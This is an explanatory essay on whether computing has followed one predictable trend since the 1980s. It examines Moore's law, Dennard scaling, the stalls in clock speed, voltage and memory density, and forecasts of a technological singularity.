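# Has computing followed one predictable course since the 1980s, and does it lead to a decisive endpoint?

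## The claim and what would have to be true for it to hold

Computers have become smaller, faster and cheaper for as long as they have existed. The best-known description of that progress is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles regularly, at first every year and later about every two years. Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, made the observation in 1965, and several writers have since based a much larger claim on it. In its strongest form, the claim is that the amount of computation a fixed sum of money buys has risen along one steady path for decades. Each advance helps produce the next, according to this claim, and progress continues when one technology replaces another, so that machines will surpass human intelligence before the middle of this century.

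The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the claim's fullest advocate. His *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) presents the chip as the fifth technology to continue the same growth in computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. The roboticist Hans Moravec projected the falling cost of computing forward in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) and expected cheap hardware fit for humanlike robots in the 2020s. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, based his expectation of superhuman intelligence in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) largely on the "amazingly steady curve" of hardware progress. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, defends a more guarded version in The Technium's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*. He argues that any civilization that discovers microelectronics will follow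 the same course, but that its economy decides how fast.

The claim combines four propositions: computing has followed one trend, the trend is predictable, it drives itself, and it ends in something decisive. Each can be true without the others. For example, a perfectly regular trend can still depend on yearly funding, and a trend that drives itself can fade gradually without leading to anything decisive.

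### Chips, and why small parts helped

A transistor is an electrically controlled switch. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon that carries many transistors and the wires between them. Before chips, workers wired separate components together by hand. In *The End of Moore's Law*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks compares chipmaking to printing. A machine shines patterns of light onto a silicon wafer, chemical steps add or etch away material in those patterns, and repeated rounds build up the circuit. Printing a chip takes about as long whether it holds few components or many, so packing in more makes each component cheaper, until defects ruin too many chips.

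Fairchild's first silicon chip, announced in 1961, held four transistors. By 2015 manufacturers could economically put more than 10 billion on one chip, according to the lithography specialist Chris Mack in IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore’s Law*. In fifty years the cost of a transistor on a chip fell from about $30 to about a billionth of a dollar, or about 35 halvings.

Moravec explains that smaller parts have less inertia, so they work faster on less energy, and more of them fit in a given space. For a few decades engineers got all of these gains together. Brooks adds a reason the shrinking could go on for so long. A digital circuit only has to tell yes from no, like someone checking whether there is a pile of sand on a table. The answer is still yes if the pile is halved, so the circuit can shrink and still do its job, unlike a milk carton, which holds less milk when it is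 made smaller.

Because a chip has both length and width, halving the width of its lines makes room for four times as many components. By Brooks's arithmetic, manufacturing equipment that becomes about 5,800 times more precise can fit 33.5 million times as many components into the same area.

Engineers call a generation of chip manufacturing a technology node. In the 1980s the industry named nodes after the memory chips they produced. In the early 1990s it switched to naming them after the size of the chip's features, now in nanometers (billionths of a meter). Current names such as "2 nm" no longer match any measured size on the chip, so smaller numbers in node names are not evidence that features have shrunk.

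### Doublings, straight lines and S-curves

Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every equal period of time. Something that doubles every two years doubles five times in ten years, growing by a factor of 2⁵, or 32. In forty years it doubles twenty times, growing by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million. The result depends heavily on the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Growth in 10 years | Growth in 40 years |
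|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1,024-fold | about 1.1 trillion-fold |
| 18 months | about 100-fold | about 107 million-fold |
| 2 years | 32-fold | about 1 million-fold |
| 3 years | about 10-fold | about 10,000-fold |

The bare statement that computing grows exponentially therefore predicts very little until someone names a doubling time.

A logarithmic chart gives equal height to equal multiples. On Moore's 1965 chart, each notch up the side stood for a doubling, and on Moravec's chart of computing costs, each major division stands for a factor of a thousand. Steady exponential growth appears as a straight line, which bends upward if the growth rate rises and downward if it falls. Kurzweil's example is the Internet, which grew from 20,000 to 80,000 connected machines over two years in the 1980s and from 20 million to 80 million over two years a decade later. Both increases have the same height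 on a logarithmic chart, though the public noticed only the later one.

On such charts, where the axis covers a dozen orders of magnitude, a forecast that is wrong by a factor of two looks accurate. But the charts do clear up the common misconception that an exponential has a "knee" where it suddenly takes off. Kurzweil wrote in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) that the early 2020s had entered the "sharply steepening part" of the curve. A pure exponential has no such part, because its growth rate is the same everywhere. The apparent knee moves when someone rescales the vertical axis.

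An S-curve also starts slowly and speeds up, but it levels off at a ceiling. In the standard formula the growth rate is r(1 − N/K), where r is the full rate, N the present size and K the ceiling. At 1% of the ceiling the quantity still grows at 99% of its full rate, so early data look exponential and are almost no help in locating the ceiling. A quantity that starts out doubling every two years goes from 1% of its ceiling to half of it in only about thirteen years, and by then its growth rate has fallen to half the full rate.

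In Kelly's example, the length of American railroad track doubled every decade for sixty years after 1830. An enthusiast in 1890 could have projected hundreds of millions of kilometers of track a century later, but the country ended up with fewer than 400,000. Americans still kept traveling more, by car and by plane. Kurzweil similarly argues that each computing technology follows an S-curve, but a new one takes over as the old one flattens, so overall growth remains exponential.

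### Why start in the 1980s

The trend is older than the 1980s, but that decade is a reasonable starting point because the industry had by then settled on one basic design, the metal-oxide-semiconductor (MOS) transistor. In this design, a voltage on an insulated gate turns the current on and off. MOS memory chips had become competitive with the older magnetic memory in the early 1970s. According to the Computer History Museum's *MOS DRAMs Replace Magnetic Core Arrays*, their density rose about fourfold every three years for the next thirty years, equivalent to doubling every 18 months. As chips became more densely packed, a low-power variant called CMOS became predominant because it helped prevent overheating, according to the museum's *Tortoise of Transistors Wins the Race*.

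Because the design was settled, the industry could measure progress consistently by two components. One was the DRAM chip, a computer's cheap main memory. The other was the microprocessor, a whole central processor on one chip, whose transistor count has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s. Brooks describes how the industry timed its plans by memory generations. Chipmakers knew when customers would expect the next fourfold jump in capacity, and computer designers could plan a machine two years ahead around parts that did not exist yet.

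Starting in the 1980s favors the claim somewhat, because it leaves out the early years of one-year doublings and every earlier change of technology. A smooth record since then is good evidence about MOS chips but much weaker evidence for a law that spans a century.

### What would count for and against each part

If there is one trend, different measures of progress should improve at the same rate, or one measure should keep its rate while the underlying technology changes. The Technium gives figures that cast doubt on the first possibility. Kelly puts the doubling time at 21 months for processor power and 16 months for memory density. At those rates, memory density would be ahead of processor power by a factor of 3.4 after ten years and about 140 after forty.

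The second reading is Kurzweil's, and it makes it easy to switch measures whenever the old one stops improving as predicted. Moore counted components, and the industry later counted transistors and then transistors per dollar. Kelly openly accepts such changes and concludes that Moore's law, once redefined, will never end. Nobody can test a law whose measure keeps changing, so a fair test fixes one measure in advance and keeps it.

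A prediction needs a number and a date, written down before the event. Moore's 1965 article meets this standard because it implied that a chip in 1975 would hold about 65,000 components, up from 64. Mack reports that Intel was by then preparing a chip with about 32,000, which amounts to nine of the ten forecast doublings.

A line drawn through old data is weaker evidence, because somebody picked it from many possible lines. Moore made this point in 1975. The wafers from which manufacturers cut chips had been growing as fast as the component count, and he showed that the same extrapolation led to a wafer nearly two meters across by 2000, but wafers only reached 300 millimeters. So the record has to include extrapolations that failed, and predictions such as "this will stop in ten years" have to count as forecasts too.

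The claim also depends on which curve the forecaster has in mind. In 2001 Kurzweil described doubling times that had shortened from three years to two and then to one, which bends the line on a logarithmic chart upward. In the Science Friday interview *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he called the line "absolutely straight." The two descriptions conflict for the decades they both cover, and they imply very different futures.

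The idea that the trend drives itself has a precise version, which Kurzweil set out in 2001. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys and W the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. Then

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V, which together give dW/dt = c₁c₂W.

In Kurzweil's model, better computers speed up the growth of knowledge, and that knowledge is used to build better computers. This loop produces exponential growth. To get faster than exponential growth, Kurzweil adds the assumption that spending on computation also rises exponentially, independently of the loop. That money comes from customers and investors, who can stop spending it.

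The result also depends on dW/dt being exactly proportional to W. In the more general equation dW/dt = kWᵃ, growth is exponential only when a is exactly 1. If each advance makes the next one harder to find, a is below 1 and W grows only as a power of time. If a is above 1, W becomes infinite at a finite date, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense.

There is evidence for some feedback. During the 1980s computer workstations replaced chip designers' drafting boards, and Moravec reports that the time needed to bring a new generation of computers to market fell from two years to less than nine months. But Mack, who has spent a career in chip printing, argues that nothing about Moore's law was inevitable and that companies kept it going because they expected it to continue and feared falling behind. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* (1998) makes the same objection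 about technology in general, arguing that it results from the choices of engineers, planners and companies with a stake in it.

Kelly replies that belief cannot be the whole cause. Magnetic storage began improving exponentially in 1956, long before anyone had named the pattern, while solar cells and batteries did not, even though investors would have welcomed it. The solar example has not held up well. Kurzweil told Science Friday that solar cells had become 99.7% cheaper since 1975, which means their price halved about every six years on average. The amount of money and number of engineers needed to maintain the pace are more telling evidence. The trend largely sustains itself if progress continues on flat budgets and a constant number of engineers, but it depends on people pushing it if holding the same rate takes ever more of both.

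### Three different endpoints

People who say that computing is near its end can mean three things. The most modest is that chips will stop improving. Brooks thinks this is already happening, because chip components have become too small to keep halving in size. Kurzweil also expected it, by 2019 at the latest, but it didn't worry him because he thought three-dimensional circuits or another technology would take over.

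A physical limit on computation itself would apply to every kind of machine. One candidate is the Landauer limit, the minimum energy that must be released as heat when one bit is erased. Chips could stop improving far short of any such limit because the next factory costs too much. Kurzweil did not expect computation to approach its physical limits in this century.

The third endpoint is machines surpassing human intelligence. Vinge calls this the "singularity" and argues that minds greater than ours would build still greater ones on ever shorter timescales, and that our present models of the world would stop working. Kurzweil uses the word for a later event, the merging of human and machine intelligence. He stresses that the word is a metaphor and that no rate of change becomes infinite.

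This endpoint requires software as well as hardware, as Kurzweil concedes. Cheaper computing also does not automatically give AI researchers more computing power. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, described a "long stall" from 1960 to 1990, when the power available to a typical AI program stayed near one million instructions per second because researchers moved from ten-million-dollar machines to ten-thousand-dollar ones as computing became far cheaper.

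Vinge wrote in 1993 that if no singularity was coming, hardware curves would begin to level off in the early 2000s because designers could not automate the growing complexity of their work. The result would be very powerful machines that never "wake up." An early stall in hardware would therefore support that outcome and count against Vinge's singularity, but it would count against Kurzweil only if no new technology took over.

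There may also be no decisive endpoint. In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026), the economist John Quiggin describes an outcome in which AI transforms coding and mathematics but leaves other fields largely unaffected. He finds this a little more plausible at present than an AI sector that takes over the economy, but says no one can tell for sure. A decisive endpoint would have to be visible outside the computer industry, for instance as a break in economic growth or in the pace of research across many fields. It would also have to come close to a date that someone had derived from the trend beforehand.

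## How shrinking transistors made computers faster, and when each gain stopped

The chip is the easiest place to check whether computing has followed one trend. For about thirty years engineers made transistors smaller, and each time they could fit more on a chip, run them faster and get less heat from each. In 1974, Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM explained why these gains came together. Their reasoning also explains why falling voltage, another of these gains, ended first and caused others to end.

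### Why smaller transistors ran faster without running hotter

Current in a MOS transistor flows from one terminal, the source, to another, the drain, through a strip of silicon called the channel. A thin insulating layer separates the channel from the gate above it. If engineers shorten the channel without changing anything else, the drain's electric field reaches under the gate, and the transistor turns on at too low a voltage.

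Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, avoided this by changing everything together. They divided every dimension by a factor k, including the thickness of the insulator. They also divided all voltages by k and multiplied the concentration of impurity atoms in the silicon by k. An electric field is a voltage divided by a distance, so the field stays the same, and electrons cross a shorter channel at the same speed. The rest follows step by step:

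- **Capacitance** (the charge a part holds per volt) is proportional to area divided by insulator thickness. It changes by (1/k²)/(1/k) = 1/k.
- **Current** is proportional to the channel's width divided by its length, times voltage squared, divided by insulator thickness. The width-to-length ratio stays the same, so current changes by (1/k²)/(1/k) = 1/k.
- **Delay** is the time the current needs to move the charge, or capacitance times voltage divided by current. It changes by (1/k)(1/k)/(1/k) = 1/k, so the clock can run k times as fast.
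- **Power per transistor** is voltage times current, which changes by 1/k².
- **Power per area** stays the same, because k² times as many transistors fit in the same space and each uses 1/k² of the power.

The energy of one switch is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared, so it falls to 1/k³ of its previous value. A square millimeter of silicon can therefore do k³ times as many switching operations per second on the same power. The National Research Council's *The New Global Ecosystem in Advanced Computing* (2012) gives 1.4 as the typical k for one generation. At that rate, each generation fits twice as many transistors in the same area, makes each one 40% faster, and allows nearly three times as much switching on the same power.

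Dennard's team tested the rules with k = 5, shrinking a typical commercial transistor with a 5-micrometer channel to one with a 1-micrometer channel. When they rescaled the small transistor's voltages and currents by five, its current-voltage curves nearly matched those of the large one. They attributed the exact match in current to luck. Electrons moved about 10% less easily in the smaller transistor's more heavily doped silicon.

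Wires did not get faster as they shrank. When a wire's width, thickness and length all shrink by a factor of k, its cross-section falls by k² but its length by only k, so its resistance rises by k. Its capacitance falls by k, and because signal delay depends on resistance times capacitance, the delay stays the same. According to *Thermodynamic Computing* (Conte, DeBenedictis and colleagues, 2019), wire delays began to dominate in the mid-1990s. Designers responded by making processors execute several instructions at once, which hid the delays from the user.

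### What happens when the voltage stays put

Power per area is the number of transistors per area, times the capacitance of each, times the clock speed, times the voltage squared. If the voltage stays fixed while everything else follows Dennard's rules, power per area grows by k² × (1/k) × k × 1 = k² each generation. With k = 1.4, heat per square millimeter about doubles each generation and is about fifteen times as high after four.

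| Change per generation, k = 1.4 | Voltage falls with size | Voltage fixed, clock rises | Voltage and clock fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per area | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Clock speed | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | × 1 |
| Energy per switch | ÷ 2.7 | ÷ 1.4 | ÷ 1.4 |
| Power per area | × 1 | × 2 | × 1.4 |

As the last column shows, even if designers keep the clock speed the same, a chip full of smaller transistors gives off 40% more heat with each generation unless some of the transistors sit idle.

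Chipmakers had shrunk transistors without lowering the voltage once before. From the early 1980s to the mid-1990s, they kept the supply at 5 volts so that new chips would work in existing systems, while features shrank from 2 micrometers to half a micrometer. This was practical because they had just switched to CMOS, which used roughly a tenth of the power of the older nMOS circuits, according to *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005). The voltage then fell until the 130-nanometer generation of the early 2000s.

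It is less clear how closely voltage followed the rules. Horowitz and colleagues found that it fell roughly in proportion to feature size. Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues (2012), who also included Horowitz, studied *CPU DB*, a Stanford database of 790 processors from 17 manufacturers. They found that voltage fell only with the square root of feature size, so a fourfold shrink halved the voltage. The database uses the maximum voltage on each data sheet, which may explain some of the difference.

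In practice, power per area was never constant. Danowitz and colleagues found that it rose about 32-fold between 1985 and 2005. Designers had raised clock speeds much faster than Dennard's rules allowed, which was workable because chips had started out cool.

### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor never turns off completely. Heat gives electrons a spread of energies, and a few always have enough to cross the barrier that the gate sets up. Their number falls exponentially as the threshold voltage (the gate voltage at which the transistor turns on) rises. In the ideal case, cutting this leakage tenfold at room temperature (about 300 kelvin) requires raising the threshold voltage by about 60 millivolts. This is Boltzmann's constant times the absolute temperature, divided by the electron's charge (25.9 millivolts), times the natural logarithm of 10 (2.303).

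No dimension of the transistor appears in that formula, so shrinking doesn't help. Lowering the threshold from 400 to 200 millivolts raises leakage by a factor of at least 10^(200/60), or about 2,000. That increase is tolerable in one transistor but not across a billion. Real transistors need more than the ideal 60 millivolts for each tenfold cut in leakage. In an example from Horowitz and colleagues, a hundredfold cut requires raising the threshold by about 160 millivolts, or 80 for each factor of ten.

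Dennard and colleagues warned about leakage in their original paper, though Semiconductor Engineering's *Dennard's Law* says the paper ignored it. They wrote that turn-off behavior "does not scale as desired" and saw a particular problem for memory chips. They considered cooling the chip by the factor k, which would restore the scaling in principle, but rejected the idea because electrons move more easily in cold silicon, which would have upset the rule for current.

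Engineers could still have lowered the supply voltage while leaving the threshold alone. But a transistor's speed depends on the difference between the two, so this saves energy by making the transistor slower. Horowitz and colleagues calculated the best combinations of supply and threshold voltage for a simple 90-nanometer circuit. A little extra speed took about sixty times as much energy at 1 volt as it did at 0.55 volts. They also found that a well-designed chip's leakage energy should be about 30% of its switching energy. Fast chips leak because their designers chose a low threshold, since a higher one would have increased energy use elsewhere.

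Current also leaked through the insulator under the gate. Electrons can tunnel through a thin enough layer, and according to *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026), this leakage became significant when the layer was less than seven atoms thick. Flautner, Hu and colleagues predicted that new "high-k" insulators could control this leakage by 2010. These materials let the gate control the channel through a thicker layer. Chipmakers introduced them in 2007, so the forecast was a good one. But high-k insulators did not change the 60-millivolt limit.

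In the regression lines fitted in *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law*, the energy of a single switch first halved about every 16 months, and later only about every 38 months. Under Dennard's rules, with a new generation every two years, it should halve every 16 or 17 months, or about every 49 if the voltage stays fixed. The early rate thus matches the theory almost exactly, while the later one is somewhat faster than a fixed voltage would allow. In 2006, Dennard himself, with Cai and Kumar, rewrote the scaling rules for a constant supply voltage in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*.

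### What stalled around 2005 and what kept going

Gains in clock speed stopped first. Intel canceled two planned processors, Tejas and Jayhawk, in 2004, when power density limited clock speeds to about 4 gigahertz, according to *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025). Hobbyists who run processors beyond their specifications had reached only 9.1 gigahertz by March 2024, according to *All-optical computing with beyond 100-GHz clock rates* (2025).

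Voltage is only part of the explanation. Between Intel's 80386 of 1985 and the Pentium 4, the clock became 200 times as fast, while features shrank 16-fold, which by Dennard's rules should have made it only 16 times as fast. Danowitz and colleagues trace most of the difference to designers who cut each instruction into smaller steps, so that less had to happen in each tick. The 80386 had two such steps and the last Pentium 4 design had more than thirty. Without this change, they estimate, processors in 2012 would have run at only about 500 megahertz. Very short steps waste energy, so designers had to stop shortening them and went back to doing more work per tick. Clock speeds had risen faster than transistors improved, and after 2005 they levelled off while transistors caught up.

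Chips kept gaining transistors, and designers used them to put several processors, or cores, on each chip. They did this partly because a core's performance grows only with about the square root of its transistor count, a regularity known as Pollack's rule, which roughly fits the Stanford data. Doubling the size of one core therefore makes it about 40% faster, while two cores can in principle do twice the work. Using several cores can also save energy. If a core running at half speed can work at 30% lower voltage, two of them do the work of one fast core on about half the power.

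Extra cores speed up a task only if the work can be divided among them. Amdahl's law gives the speedup from n cores as 1/(s + (1 − s)/n), where s is the fraction of the task that must run one step after another. With 64 cores and 1% of the work in sequence, the speedup is 39. With 10% in sequence it is under 9, and adding more cores can never raise it above 10. Hennessy (2020), a computer architect and former president of Stanford, dates the multicore era from 2005 to 2017 and gives this law as a main reason it disappointed. Some general-purpose processors now have dozens of cores, according to *General-Purpose Multicore Architectures* (2024), but a program that cannot use the extra cores gains nothing from them.

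Such programs can run only as fast as a single core allows. Single cores kept getting faster, though by less than benchmark scores suggest. Early assessments differed. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) reported that single-processor performance "now improves at a modest pace, if at all." A year later, Danowitz and colleagues found that it was still rising with each new design, even after they allowed for clock speed and memory. But they warned that better software inflates the scores they used. On one standard test, scores for the same hardware rose 18-fold as compilers improved, and some "single-core" scores may have drawn on several cores.

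### Transistor counts to 2025

The Stanford database covered the years up to about 2012. Its successor is the MIT Processor Database, which MIT released on November 17, 2026. The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey and Zachary Schmidt began compiling it about five years earlier and later partnered with Neil Thompson's group at MIT. According to Koomey (2026), in *MIT processor database just released*, it covers CPUs, the general-purpose processors in every computer, and GPUs, the highly parallel chips first built for graphics.

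Koomey concludes in *What's next for computing?* (2026) that "Moore's law is definitely slowing." His evidence is a graph that compares the average number of transistors on a CPU in each year from 1975 to 2025 with a line that doubles every two years. The graph is better evidence that transistor counts have fallen below that line than of when they began to do so.

*Moore's law, checked against 247 real chips* (The Stochastic Parrot, 2026), an automated analysis of Wikipedia's table of microprocessors, gives a rougher estimate of the size of the slowdown. From 1970 to 2026, transistor counts doubled every 2.12 years, which left them at about a third of what a strict two-year doubling would have produced. The doubling time was 2.08 years in the earlier half of the data and 2.44 years in the later half. Over a decade, the earlier rate gives 28-fold growth and the later rate 17-fold.

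The difference between the halves is not statistically significant, and Wikipedia's editors did not choose their chips as a representative sample. The trend accounted for 88% of the variation between chips in the earlier half but only 35% in the later half, because the later chips include both small phone processors and huge server parts. The table is therefore weak evidence against Koomey, whose team collected its data for this purpose. Both sources are compatible with a moderate slowdown but not with a sudden stop.

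GPU arithmetic performance grew steadily between 2006 and 2023, while CPU clock speeds barely increased. *KHARMA* (2024), a paper on astrophysics simulation software, fits the GPU growth over that period with the curve 2^(0.49t), where t is in years. Performance therefore doubled about every two years, for a total gain of about 320-fold.

### Logic, SRAM and DRAM went separate ways

The number of transistors on a chip can rise even when they shrink slowly, because the chip can get bigger. Danowitz and colleagues found that in the 25 years after the 80386, the area of a transistor shrank almost 4,000-fold while the number per processor rose 16,000-fold. The number doubled every 1.8 years, whereas shrinking alone would have doubled it every 2.1 years. Larger chips, more layers of wiring and a bigger share of densely packed memory accounted for the difference. After 2005 transistors were packed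 less efficiently, and each took up about twice as much area as before when measured in the smallest squares that could be printed.

Density is a better measure than transistor count of whether shrinking still works. Logic, the circuits that do the calculating, is still getting denser, but slowly. When TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, moved from its 5 nm generation in 2020 to its 3 nm generation in 2023, the density of its densest chips rose by about 35%. At that pace, density takes about seven years to double. One step between generations is too little to establish a trend, but Hennessy (2026) points out in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI* that the intervals between generations are also growing.

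SRAM, the fast memory built into processors, has improved less. For decades its cells halved in area with each generation, like everything else on the chip, but then they nearly stopped shrinking. TSMC and Intel both report an SRAM density of about 38 megabits per square millimeter for their newest processes, 2 nm and 18A. That is an improvement of just under 20%, after years of very little. Even if that gain had taken only three years, SRAM density would take more than eleven years to double at the same rate.

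An SRAM cell usually stores one bit in six transistors that have to match closely. Random differences between transistors grow as they shrink, so the cell reaches its practical minimum size before ordinary logic does. This also limits the rest of the processor, because a core that runs twice as fast needs four times as much of this memory to avoid waiting for data more often, by the rule of thumb in the Stanford study. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) reports that the energy needed to hold information on a chip has also been falling more slowly, and that the cost of making each unit of chip area has been rising.

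DRAM slowed the most. Its density used to double every 18 months, but doubling now takes about a decade. A DRAM cell stores its bit as charge on a tiny capacitor, which has to hold enough charge for the chip to read it reliably. As cells shrank, manufacturers built the capacitors taller and narrower, which gets harder at every step. DRAM once improved faster than processors, but it now limits their performance.

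### What chipmakers do now instead of plain shrinking

The most direct response was to change the transistor's shape. In a flat transistor, the gate controls the channel only from above. In 2012 Intel began selling chips with channels shaped like thin upright fins, with the gate wrapped around three sides. The newest generations from TSMC and Intel use stacks of thin horizontal sheets that the gate surrounds completely. This gives the gate better control, which allows a shorter channel and brings the transistor closer to the ideal of 60 millivolts of gate voltage for each tenfold change in leakage current. The new shapes can't beat that limit, so they allow a slightly lower operating voltage but don't restart its earlier decline.

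Rearranging the wiring was another way to save space. Chips traditionally carry both signal wires and power lines on the front, where they share limited space. Intel's 18A process moves the power lines to the back of the silicon. This makes the basic circuit cell smaller without shrinking any of its features, and leaves room for thicker power lines, which waste less energy.

Chipmakers also stack components vertically. High-bandwidth memory, which AI processors use, is a stack of vertically connected DRAM chips. It puts more memory close to the processor, though each layer still holds only as much as ordinary DRAM technology allows. In June 2026, IBM announced a prototype that stacks the transistors themselves, doubling their density. Heat is the obstacle to stacking many more layers, because those in the middle have no exposed surface to cool.

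Manufacturers put several chips, or dies, in one package mostly because of defects. If defects fall at random, the chance that a die has none is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per area and A is the die's area. With one defect per 10 square centimeters, 45% of 8-square-centimeter dies work, compared with 82% of 2-square-centimeter dies. A manufacturer who tests small dies and joins four good ones therefore wastes far less silicon. The manufacturer can also use the newest process only for logic and make the memory, which would hardly shrink anyway, on an older, cheaper one. However, sending signals between dies takes more energy than sending them within one.

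Putting several dies in one package makes transistor counts harder to interpret. A package with two identical dies has twice as many transistors as a package with one, even though the transistors are no smaller. Moore's original observation already included growth from larger chips, so counting the whole package is defensible, but the count then rises when manufacturers add dies as well as when they shrink transistors.

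Specialized circuits get more out of each transistor. A CPU uses much of its area and energy to guess which instruction comes next and reorder the work. GPU designers leave most of that out and fill the space with arithmetic units, so GPU performance could keep rising with the number of transistors. According to Hennessy, such designs won because they do more arithmetic for each memory access and devote fewer resources to control. Makers of general-purpose processors have adopted the idea too. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Design Shifts As Fundamental Laws Run Out Of Steam*, IBM's Christian Jacobi describes building AI circuits into the company's mainframe processor so that data doesn't have to leave the chip. But such circuits suit only some work, and removing the overhead gives a one-time gain.

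### Do these curves amount to one trend?

Until about 2005, the measures in the table came close to following one course. They improved at different rates, but each doubled, or halved in the case of energy, about every one to three years.

| Measure | Earlier doubling time | Recent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | about 2.5 years | no sustained growth |
| Transistors per microprocessor | 2.1 years | about 2.4 years |
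| GPU arithmetic performance | – | about 2 years |
| Energy per switch (halving time) | 16 months | about 3 years |
| SRAM density | one generation, 2 to 3 years | more than 11 years |
| DRAM density | 18 months | about 10 years |

Those early rates were similar because they had a common cause. The factor k appears in every line of Dennard's derivation, so shrinking the transistor improved its density, speed and energy use in fixed proportion. The rates still matched only loosely, since over twenty years they amount to about 250-fold growth in clock speed and 10,000-fold growth in DRAM density.

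Once the voltage stopped falling, the measures no longer scaled together with k. At recent rates, GPU performance grows by a factor of about 30 in ten years, transistors per microprocessor by 17 and DRAM density by 2, while clock speed barely changes. The divergence extends beyond processors and their memory. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), MIT Technology Review reported in October 2026 that growth in magnetic storage density has become very slow and that the growth of optical fiber capacity is flattening.

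The number of transistors per processor is the best remaining candidate for a single steady trend, because its growth has slowed only moderately through several changes of transistor design. But it no longer predicts how much faster a computer will be. Since 2005, programs that run one step at a time have gained far less from the added transistors than programs that can spread their work over thousands of arithmetic units.

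## Whether Moore's law is one law, and what kept its pace

Most people now use "Moore's law" to mean the growth in the number of transistors per chip, which has been the steadiest of the chip measures that once improved together. Moore counted something slightly different in 1965 and changed what he counted in 1975. Later writers gave the same name to improvements in memory density, processor speed and the price of computing. These versions have different doubling times, so one can hold while another fails.

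### The cheapest chip, 1965

In 1965 many customers still wanted to buy separate transistors and design their own circuits. Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, recalls that he wrote his original article that year to persuade them that chips had a future. He based his argument on a curve of cost per component. The curve reflects a trade-off, because putting more components on a chip spreads the chip's cost across them but also means losing more chips to defects.

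A simple model gives the shape of this cost curve. Suppose that making a chip costs a fixed amount C, and that each component has a small chance 1/M of containing a defect. A chip with N components then works with a probability of about e^(−N/M), so each working component costs

C / (N × e^(−N/M)).

The cost per component is high when N is small, because the chip's cost is spread over few components, and when N is large, because most chips fail. It is lowest at N = M, where about 37% of the chips work. If engineers make defects half as likely, M doubles. The chip with the lowest cost per component then holds twice as many components, and each one costs half as much.

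Moore estimated that the design with the lowest cost per component held about 10 components in 1962 and about 50 in 1965. He predicted that it would hold 1,000 by 1970, at a tenth of the cost per component. He then drew a line through the most complex chips he knew of, from a single transistor in 1959 to a chip with 50 to 60 components in 1965, and extended it to 1975. He thought he could treat these chips as roughly the cheapest per component, because the cost per component rose so steeply in chips more complex than the cheapest design.

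The two arguments gave slightly different rates. Along the line, the number of components doubled every year, while an increase from 10 to 50 components in three years means doubling every 15 or 16 months. Moore wrote in 1995 that he "did not expect much precision in this estimate."

In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), Ilkka Tuomi pointed out that in 1965 Moore had treated the costs of designing a chip and building a factory as negligible, and had assumed that customers would buy whatever the industry could make. Both assumptions failed within a few years.

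### The most complex chip, 1975

By 1975 Moore was plotting the most complex chips on sale, whether or not they were the cheapest per component. He attributed the growth in complexity since 1959 partly to larger chips and finer lines, and the rest to "circuit and device cleverness," which mostly meant squeezing out wasted space between components.

| Source of growth, 1959–1975 | Factor | Doublings | Share of doublings |
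|---|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20 | 4.3 | 27% |
| Finer lines | 32 | 5.0 | 31% |
| Cleverness | 100 | 6.6 | 42% |
| All three | 64,000 | 16 | 100% |

The three factors multiply, so their shares have to be measured in doublings. Moore said in 1975 that cleverness had supplied half of the progress, and in 1995 he lowered this to about 40%. Schaller (1996), in *The Origin, Nature, and Implications of "Moore's Law"*, misread Moore's chart as giving cleverness one-third of the growth, and Tuomi misread it as giving two-thirds. The total of 64,000 is also too high, because the newest chip on Moore's graph held about 32,000 components by his own later count. Using the lower count removes one doubling from cleverness's share.

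That chip was a charge-coupled device (CCD), a type of memory that stores bits as small packets of charge in adjacent cells. It had no wasted space left, so Moore concluded that clever design could add no more components and that further gains could come only from larger chips and finer lines. Larger chips and finer lines had together produced 9.3 doublings in 16 years, or one about every 21 months, which Moore rounded up to two years.

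But he thought the slowdown was still a few years away. Intel, which he had co-founded in 1968, was developing two larger CCD memories, and he expected them to keep the industry close to annual doubling until then. Then engineers discovered that alpha particles from the chip's packaging could corrupt stored bits. CCDs were especially sensitive to this, and Intel never brought the larger memories to market.

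The slowdown therefore started immediately. Five more years of annual doubling would have multiplied the component count by 32, whereas doubling every 21 months multiplies it by between 7 and 8 over the same period. In 1995 Moore compared his forecast with the record and found that growth since 1975 had closely followed the combined trend of chip size and line width. He had analyzed the causes correctly, but his forecast was wrong because he had also used inside knowledge about products that failed.

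### The years missing from the graph

Moore's 1975 graph has four points from the early 1960s and a cluster from around 1970, but none from 1965 to 1968. In 1979 he explained that hardly any product of those years had come close to the limit of what was possible. The industry could already make complex chips, but it didn't know what to put on them. Chip packages had too few connections, and complex circuits tended to be so specialized that a customer might need only 10 to 100 of a given type.

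Tuomi recounts that chipmakers avoided this problem, without solving it, by making chips for pocket calculators and computer memory. Calculators needed only a few chips and sold in large numbers. Memory chips were easy to design because they repeat the same cell thousands of times, and every computer maker could use them.

The graph leaves out the years that fell short, so it shows the upper limit of what the industry could do. Most ordinary chips were far below that limit. On a similar graph that Moore published in 1979, most of Intel's chips from 1977 and 1978 had between a tenth and a thousandth as many components as the line indicated.

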